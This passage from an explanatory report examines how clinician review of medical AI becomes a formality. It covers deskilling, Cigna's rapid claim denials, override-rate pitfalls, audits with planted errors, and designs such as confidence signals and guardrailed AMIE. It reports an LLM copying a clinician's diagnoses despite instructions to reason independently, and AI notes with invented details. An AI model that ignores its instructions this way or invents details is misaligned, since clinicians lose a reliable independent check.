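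The errors in these experiments are also unusual because researchers can plant only mistakes they know to be mistakes, and graders must be able to recognise them from the written case. Prescribing propranolol to a patient whose asthma appears only in a scanned letter isn't an error of that kind, so a doctor could score perfectly in every experiment above and still send that recommendation.

Doctors reviewing written cases also can't use much of what they would normally bring to a review. They can't examine the patient, ask another question, or recall that this patient always plays down his pain. The cardiologist who explained the two conflicting heart measurements could do so only because the trial gave that doctor more information than AMIE had. Written cases also give the AI the relevant facts in clear prose, which a frightened patient wouldn't provide. In live encounters, information exchange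 between user and model is a known weakness. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic LLMs comes from static written cases or structured tasks, so the comparisons between AI alone and doctors alone probably favour the AI.

The stakes in a simulation also differ from those in practice. A physician may be less careful because a bad reply won't harm a patient, or more careful because she knows researchers will read it. The review of 140 studies found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and rarely measured patient outcomes. A corrected diagnosis may not change the treatment, and a doctor who misses an error at first may catch it days later, when a blood test comes back.

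## How clinician review becomes a formality

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and planted errors still misled many of them. Clinicians in ordinary practice often have much less time. If they also have no way to check or stop what the software does, their oversight becomes nominal, because they sign off with no realistic chance of catching an error.

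In a 2026 commentary described by Duke Health, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say that clinicians need knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene to keep their review from becoming a formality. They ask hospitals to plan for all four conditions from the time they buy a system until they retire it, because a reviewer who lacks even one may be unable to stop an error.

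### Knowledge of the system, and the skill to check it

An endocrinologist who disagrees with an AI that reads thyroid images needs to know how often it mistakes cysts for cancers. If 1 in 100 of the apparent cysts it flags turns out to be cancer, she can dismiss most of these flags with some confidence, but if 1 in 3 does, she should look again. She sees too few such patients to work out the rate herself, so she depends on the developer or the hospital to tell her. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician can't inspect the training data, change an update, or detect by herself that the model's performance has drifted.

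A clinician also needs enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, and regular use of AI may erode that skill. The best-known evidence for this loss, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they started using it regularly. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most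 of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as in workload or patient mix, could explain part of the fall. Sánchez therefore treats it as a signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The study also measured how well doctors find adenomas without AI, not how well they check the AI's work. Doctors who find fewer adenomas alone would presumably also find fewer of those the AI misses, but nobody tested that.

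Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with version 2 of a tool called GI Genius, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

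| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often at the end than at the start, and three found them less often.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their study tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors during a period when they were still using it for other patients. Deskilling may therefore be real but temporary. A doctor who moves to a hospital without AI might then regain her skill, but this is less reassuring for oversight, because a clinician who reviews AI output every day never gets the break that might restore hers.

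The Norwegian result is also a weak test for experienced doctors. The AI didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Two other studies also found no loss of skill. In one by Okumura and others, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after a clinic introduced the technology, though doctors might otherwise have improved over the three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI later did better on quality measures, but it covered only six doctors. On this evidence, a hospital shouldn't assume that AI is eroding its doctors' skills. It could check fairly easily by switching the tool off for some colonoscopies and tracking the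 detection rate.

### Time to assess the output

A reviewer with 1,000 outputs to check in an eight-hour day has under 29 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, she can read about 115 words in that time, with no time left to open the patient's chart. Giving each output five minutes would take 83 hours, so finishing in one day would require more than ten reviewers.

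The American health insurer Cigna is an unusually well-documented case of much faster review. Its system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. This is simple matching, and Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that it is even an "algorithm". But as in many AI systems, the software proposes a decision and a doctor has to approve it.

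In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took about 10 seconds. Alan Muney, whose team created PxDx, said its denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse".

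Cigna disputes this. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that denials affected only payment because patients had already received the care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim, and could rely on policies based on medical evidence.

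A Cigna spreadsheet lists 121,000 denials by one doctor in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the spreadsheet counts denials, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about it.

If, as Cigna's description suggests, the doctor sees mainly the codes that the software has already compared, she can repeat the comparison but is unlikely to find a reason to overrule the software. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test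 justified.

The reviews were probably short by design. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor involved, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, ordinary reviews would have cost more than the denials saved. Appeals were unlikely to make up for the missing scrutiny, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

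Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let part of the case proceed. The remaining claims accuse Cigna of breaching its duties to members and violating California's unfair competition law. A ruling at this stage doesn't decide who is right, as Courthouse News explains. In August 2026, both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek class-action status, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A parallel case is under way in Connecticut, and neither court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

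### Authority to challenge it

A clinician may have every right to reject an output and still pay a price for doing so. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues is in this position when the AI flags what she takes for a harmless cyst. Her choice has four possible outcomes:

| | The nodule is harmless | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag | The patient has a needless biopsy | The patient gets a timely diagnosis |
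| She overrides it | The patient avoids a biopsy, and the doctor has to justify her decision in writing | The diagnosis comes late, and the doctor may be liable |

Suppose an AI system flags 100 nodules for biopsy, and a doctor who thinks they are all benign is right about 95. If she accepts every flag, 95 patients have needless biopsies, but few people will blame her because each biopsy looks like ordinary caution. If she overrides every flag, she has to write 100 justifications, and five diagnoses are delayed under her name. A doctor who cares about her patients might still override most of the flags, but the arrangement encourages her to accept them.

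Toro-Tobon and colleagues use the example to support an argument and don't report how often doctors give in to the AI. Some clinicians do resist. Radiologists in the MASAI trial recalled fewer than half of the women whose scans the software rated as extra-high risk, but rejecting a flag fitted their usual practice of recalling few women. The endocrinologist in the example has no such practice to protect her if she overrides the AI.

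Managers can also weaken clinicians' authority through what they measure. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A director who opened patients' files would have cleared fewer cases, and the scorecard, as ProPublica describes it, did not count any bad denials she found.

### Practical ability to intervene

A clinician who spots a problem and has the authority to act on it may still be unable to do anything useful. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and executive at Penn Medicine, gives the example of an AI tool that finds signs of possible heart disease on a scan or heart tracing. The patient then needs an ultrasound, but the wait may be long.

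Suppose the tool flags 100 patients a week and the hospital has 40 free ultrasound appointments. After ten weeks, 600 people are waiting. A cardiologist who reviews every flag can move the sickest patients to the front and remove the false alarms. But if most of the flags are sound, she still can't get the remaining patients examined in time. At Jefferson Health, another Philadelphia hospital group, AI searched a year of MRI scans for missed neurological conditions and found more than the team could handle. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care recommends calculating the extra demand before switching a tool on.

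An intervention can also come too late. Under the contract for the second phase of Utah's prescription pilot, physicians check renewals after they go out. A physician who finds a dangerous renewal can call the patient, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* therefore recommends that clinicians be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision, which is harder than disagreeing with it.

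Switching the system off helps only if clinicians can still do the work themselves. A doctor who performs colonoscopies can turn off a faulty AI tool, but if her unaided detection rate has fallen from 28% to 22%, her patients get a worse examination than they would have had before the tool arrived. Deskilling would then have weakened her ability both to check the AI and to do the work without it.

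### The argument over symbolic oversight

Some critics think these failures are normal. In a Lancet viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh, Rawan Abulibdeh and others say that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, making oversight "symbolic rather than substantive". They consider constant human review unrealistic, and possibly a source of extra risk, in countries where doctors have very large patient loads. Adusumalli, who helps run a well-funded American health system, likewise says there are "not enough humans".

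The viewpoint also argues that some harms are visible only across many patients, so a doctor reviewing one patient at a time couldn't detect them even with plenty of time. Suppose a model misses a disease in 20% of patients who have it, but in 40% of older women from one minority. A doctor who sees ten such women with the disease in a year can expect four misses instead of two. But she would have a 12% chance of seeing four or more even if the model were no worse for this group, so four misses wouldn't be enough to show her the difference. Detecting it requires combining the records of many doctors, which the four conditions don't provide for when applied only to the reviewer.

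Abulibdeh and others want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems and more of the liability to fall on the organisations that build and use them. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II reaches a related conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he thinks the current system relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely and urges policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in oversight.

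Other reviews find benefits in human involvement. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that it improves diagnostic accuracy and reduces medical errors compared with either AI or clinicians alone. Lazaros and colleagues also favour it for healthcare, partly because only qualified people can be accountable for medical decisions. Their examples include a system for prostate scans in which radiologists confirm, change or reject the AI's assessment.

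Neither side has measured how often review in ordinary care is a formality. The Lancet viewpoint draws on social theory and studies of automation bias, which explain how review can fail. The trials with planted errors confirm that it does fail for many doctors. The PxDx case comes from one insurer that had a financial reason to keep reviews short, so we can't generalize from it to hospitals.

The claim by Olawade and colleagues is broader and has weaker support. Their review did not pool results or extract data in a standard way. It also excluded studies that looked only at fully automated AI, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether people improve on such systems. Vaccaro and colleagues did pool results, and found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The accountability argument of Lazaros and colleagues may well be right, but it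 is a reason to keep a responsible person involved, not evidence that this person catches errors.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are looking at different settings. Researchers who test human-AI teams usually give the clinician enough time, a clear task and no penalty for disagreeing. The critics are describing busy clinics that lack some of these conditions. Both could be right, and a good trial result would then apply only to hospitals that reproduce the trial's conditions.

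### Signs that an outsider could check

A regulator, journalist or patient group could learn a lot about a particular hospital without watching anyone work. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information, with what power to reverse them, and how they record the review. A hospital that can't produce such a document probably hasn't thought much about the question. Its logs would then show whether practice matches the document:

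| Sign of nominal oversight | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews take less time than reading the output would | Times of opening and approval | The reviewer already knew the case |
| One click approves many outputs | Approval logs | The outputs are routine and nearly identical |
| Reviewers rarely open the patient's record | Access logs | The review screen already shows the relevant facts |
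| Overriding takes more steps than accepting | The software's screens | Developers use the reasons to improve the model |
| Managers track reviewers' speed | Scorecards and contracts | They track missed errors too |
| Appeals often reverse approved decisions | Appeal records | People appeal only the most doubtful ones |
| Reviewers almost never override | Override rates for each reviewer | The AI is almost always right |

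It takes several of these signs together to make a strong case that review has become a formality. If ProPublica's account is accurate, PxDx had at least the first three, and the company also tracked speed. The main obstacle to checking for these signs is that the hospital or vendor holds the logs and may have no duty to publish them.

The override rate is the most tempting figure to ask for because it is a single number that most systems could easily record. By itself, however, it says very little. It depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how well the reviewer works, as these three hypothetical clinics illustrate. The numbers are per 1,000 outputs:

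| | AI's errors | Errors overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, accurate AI | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor AI | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 90 |
| Distrustful reviewer, accurate AI | 10 | 3 | 97 | 10% | 104 |

The first two clinics have the same override rate, but 45 times as many errors reach patients in the second. The third clinic looks the most vigilant because it has the highest override rate, but its results are the worst. A regulator who set a minimum override rate of 5% would approve only the third clinic, and would give reviewers at other clinics a reason to reject good outputs.

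A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 8% to 2% in a year, the developer may have fixed the model, the reviewers may have stopped checking its output, or both. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make.

To tell these situations apart, someone has to find out how many of the accepted outputs were wrong. A hospital could have a second clinician assess a random sample of the cases with accepted outputs, without seeing the AI's output or the first clinician's decision. This check would find about one error per 1,000 accepted outputs in the first clinic in the table and about 91 per 1,000 in the second, where a sample of 100 would probably be enough to expose the problem.

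## Designs that make clinician review more effective

An audit like this can show that a reviewer lets errors through, but not how to help her catch them. Training alone may not be enough, since planted errors still sometimes misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of it. Researchers have also tried changing what the reviewer sees, when she sees it, and which part of the work she does.

### Directing her attention

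A reviewer who can't check everything needs to know which outputs to check. In a 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the team behind the Pakistani trial tested a warning signal for this purpose. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI judged six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

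According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time, an average of 70% produces a red light and an average of 90% produces an orange one.

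Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, bad advice in half the cases had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the signals may recover roughly half of that loss. This comparison is loose because the two trials used different models, and the confidence interval includes a trivial benefit. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Knowing this would help in deciding whether to include the light, which needs three more LLM ratings for every recommendation, while the accuracy figure is one line of text.

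Wrong ratings could make the reviewer catch fewer errors than she would without the light. For example, a doctor without the light might catch 50 of 100 wrong recommendations. With it, she might be more careful when it is red and catch 80% of the errors it flags, but relax when it isn't and catch only 30% of the rest. She would then catch 65 errors if the light turned red for 70 of the 100, but only 40 if it turned red for 20. With these numbers, the light has to flag more than 40% of the errors to improve her review.

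The light is most likely to fail when all three models make the same mistake. If the patient's asthma appears only in a scanned letter that none of the models has processed, all three may give propranolol full confidence, and the doctor sees a green light. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from its own model family. The researchers had planted the errors, so a model that could solve the case had a fair chance of detecting them. A model may be much less likely to detect its own mistake, because it can repeat the mistake when it rates the answer.

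The trial's high error rate also made the light more useful than it would be in a clinic. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 70% of those and 10% of the correct ones, the doctor sees 14 justified warnings and 98 false ones. She may soon ignore red lights, as clinicians ignore other alarms, or start rejecting correct recommendations because of them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

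A doctor who reads the AI's answer first may never form an opinion of her own. One remedy is to hide the answer until she has entered hers. The software then shows both, and she decides whether to change her mind.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the AI or the clinician should assess a case first, using 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. After both had assessed the case, the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and added comments. They report accuracy of 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician went first, and 75% when clinicians used only conventional resources. Either order seems to be better than conventional resources alone, but a three-point gap in a trial of this size is weak evidence that one order is better than the other.

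In the clinician-first arrangement, the AI could also see the clinician's answer and often copied it, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, and in 3% when it went first. Lopez and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave LLMs misleading lists. Having the AI finish its answer before it receives the clinician's should easily fix this. The trial's comparison may therefore underrate the clinician-first order.

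Other research supports giving advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. This is a drawback of making doctors commit to a diagnosis first, because they may then dismiss a good suggestion. But average accuracy is a poor test of whether doctors should commit first. If most of the advice is right, doctors will do well by starting from it, and the average will not show what happens in the few cases where it is wrong.

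Doctors still change their answers after committing to them. In a randomised trial (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*), physicians revised their first decisions about a patient with chest pain after seeing advice from GPT-4, and their accuracy improved.

Clinicians who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's don't always revise it for good reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Committing to a grade first didn't stop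 them from taking the AI's agreement as reassurance, even if they hadn't looked at the image again.

The main drawback of having doctors record their own answer before seeing the AI's is the extra time it takes. If a doctor needs 30 seconds to approve an output and five minutes to work out her own answer, 100 cases take 50 minutes to approve and more than eight hours to work out independently. A hospital that bought the software to save time is unlikely to accept that for every case, but it could require a first answer for high-risk decisions or a random sample. In the sample, the hospital could also compare the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, her final answer and the eventual diagnosis to count how often the AI led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to make one.

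### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the AI's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Spitzer and colleagues tested how much the format matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz, each with a short text and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

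| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

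Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning as with almost none. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often with the full reasoning, and had more of them to follow because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to write out its reasoning. In cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the format may have some benefit of its own, but it doesn't seem to help doctors spot errors.

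The result for lists is more worrying, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and a list looks like the safer format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. But the comparison relies on very few errors. GPT-4 got five cases wrong with a single diagnosis, seven with a list and four with step-by-step reasoning. The wrong answers in one format may have been more plausible than those in another, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake without any advice.

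Other evidence also suggests that explanations don't reliably expose errors. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations in their pooled experiments either.

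More favourable studies can be misleading if they leave out bad advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when the AI marked the image as well as giving advice, and those who didn't specialise in reading X-rays gained the most. But all the advice was correct. The study shows that marks can make good advice more convincing, and they might do the same for bad advice.

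An explanation can help only if it gives the doctor something she can check. "The patient has no history of asthma" is useful if it links to the part of the record that the software searched, because she can see that the scanned letters aren't included. An accurate, fluent paragraph on why propranolol prevents migraines doesn't help her. Long explanations also take longer to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. At 240 words a minute, the difference adds about half a minute per case.

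### Separating the interview from the decision

If an AI gives a patient a diagnosis during a conversation, a doctor who reviews the conversation the next day is too late to correct the diagnosis before the patient hears it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE that avoids this problem. The AI interviews the patient but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A physician later decides what the patient will hear.

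The system, called guardrailed AMIE, runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and works in four steps:

1. One LLM-based agent interviews the patient by text, forms a list of possible diagnoses without revealing it, and asks questions to narrow it down.
2. A second agent reads each reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice, with up to three attempts.
3. A third agent writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
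4. A physician sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen. She can edit the note and the draft, and then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The physician's approval is a much firmer barrier than the second agent, because the proposed diagnosis goes nowhere until she acts.

The team tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians did the same interviews under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

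| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first (graded by an LLM) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to patient accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

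AMIE did well as an interviewer, but the reviewing physicians did not improve its diagnoses. Going by the percentages, their edits made the diagnosis better in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worse in 13, and unchanged in quality in the other 43. The independent raters also thought that the physicians had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Yet the physicians had seen a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. Reviewers' belief that they are fixing important problems is therefore not good evidence that their edits help.

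Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. AMIE's diagnoses started out better, so there was more room for edits to make them worse. The reviewers had no training for the task and couldn't contact the patient directly. Some edits removed invented details or told the patient when to seek urgent care, and the ratings may have undervalued these edits. These explanations are plausible, but there is still no sign that review made the diagnoses safer. The comparison is also unfair to the human interviewers, as the team acknowledges, because AMIE's makers designed the workflow for an AI, and clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion.

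Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. However, reviewers found the task demanding, and AMIE's long notes took them more time than the clinicians' shorter ones.

The design also makes the physician depend on an interview she didn't conduct. In one scenario, AMIE's note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A careful reviewer could have found the pain in the transcript, but not the answer to a question AMIE never asked. AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario. The clinicians covered fewer, and no good doctor would ask about every item, but a doctor who interviews the patient herself can go back and ask about something she missed.

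Other studies keep that option by having the doctor see the patient. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro interviewed 100 real patients in Boston up to five days before an urgent care visit. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. At the visit, the doctor could examine the patient and ask more questions, but AMIE had already given both of them the same list of possible diagnoses. The live supervision was a sensible precaution for a first study, but it took one physician's full attention for each chat, so it would save little or no time in routine care.

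*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial, in two Chinese hospitals, of a design that takes less of the clinician's time. PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4.0 mini, interviewed patients and wrote a report, and the specialist then saw the patient as usual. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, down from 4.4 without the chatbot. Specialists spent 15 seconds reading each report and saved more than a minute per patient. Fifteen seconds is enough to learn why the patient has come, but hardly enough to check the chatbot's reasoning. The safeguard is the specialist's own consultation, which is shorter when the chatbot is used.

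### Planting test errors

A hospital that adopts any of these designs still needs to know what share of errors its own reviewers catch. It can find out by adding outputs it knows are wrong to their queue and counting how many they correct. If it also counts how many known correct outputs they change to wrong ones, it has both reviewer rates in the error formula.

Medical researchers have done this repeatedly in experiments, including both trials in Pakistan. Sánchez describes a useful refinement in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, who began with ten correct suggestions so that the radiologists would trust the software before the errors started. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic setting, in which intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin and received safe or unsafe AI advice for six simulated patients with sepsis. The researchers first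 tried the cases on other doctors, who agreed with their safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A hospital should also check its test cases with other doctors first, because a reviewer who accepts a debatable "error" may be right.

Planting errors among real patients' cases is harder. The software must cancel a planted prescription as soon as the reviewer approves it, and a fault in that step could harm someone. An invented patient is safer, but the record must look real to the reviewer. To test whether the reviewer opens the chart, the hospital could put a scanned letter that mentions asthma in it and write a draft reply that prescribes propranolol. The hospital should tell staff that it plants some errors, but not which ones, or they may reasonably feel that it is trying to trap them.

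Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors is slow. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has an observed catch rate of 70%, but her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If she sees 50 outputs a day and one in 100 is a planted error, even those 20 take 40 working days to collect. Planting errors more often would speed this up but, as in the experiments, would probably make her more alert than usual.

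### Auditing real decisions

A blinded audit of accepted outputs finds real AI errors that the reviewer missed. To calculate a catch rate, the hospital also has to check the outputs that the reviewer rejected. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 outputs in a month and overrides 40, and auditors agree with 30 of those overrides. They then check 240 of the 960 outputs she accepted and find five errors, which suggests about 20 among all 960. She has caught 30 of roughly 50 errors, or 60%. Checking the 240 accepted outputs takes 20 hours at five minutes each. Because that sample contained only five errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

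Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark just 2% of the sound outputs in the sample as errors, they will report about ten errors instead of five, and the clinician's apparent catch rate will fall from 60% to 43%. Raters often disagree on such judgments. When Vedadi and colleagues asked three raters whether passages of earlier AI conversations contained individual medical advice, agreement was only 80%. Adding a second auditor, and a third to settle disputes, would reduce the problem but at least double the cost.

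Medical researchers have tried parts of this method. In the guardrailed AMIE study, independent raters who had the correct answers compared the notes from before and after the reviewers' edits, but the patients were actors. Brodeur and colleagues studied real patients and took each final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. Three clinicians rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and the doctors without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The study didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught. A hospital could measure this the same way if it also kept the AI's original output and a record of what the doctor changed.

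## When the AI checks the clinician: results in routine care

In all of these designs, a clinician checks the AI's work. Developers can also reverse the roles, so that the clinician examines the patient and makes a plan, and the AI comments only if it finds a problem. If the AI misses an error, the patient gets the same care as without it, unless the clinician has become less careful because she expects the AI to catch her mistakes. The AI can still do harm by persuading the clinician to abandon a good plan, or by raising so many false alarms that she stops reading them.

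Two large studies of AI checking clinicians' work come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often no specialist to consult. In both studies, Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### One visit with AI Consult

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow signal and recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect.

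As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain, the check works like this:

1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, with a prompt that contains Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
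3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before she can continue.
5. If she changes her plan, the software checks it again.

A red signal is a warning and not a hard limit, because the clinician doesn't have to change anything in response. AI Consult, like the asthma check in the propranolol example, can use only what is in the record, but Penda wrote the prompt so that missing vital signs trigger a red signal.

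Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

### Fewer errors on the record

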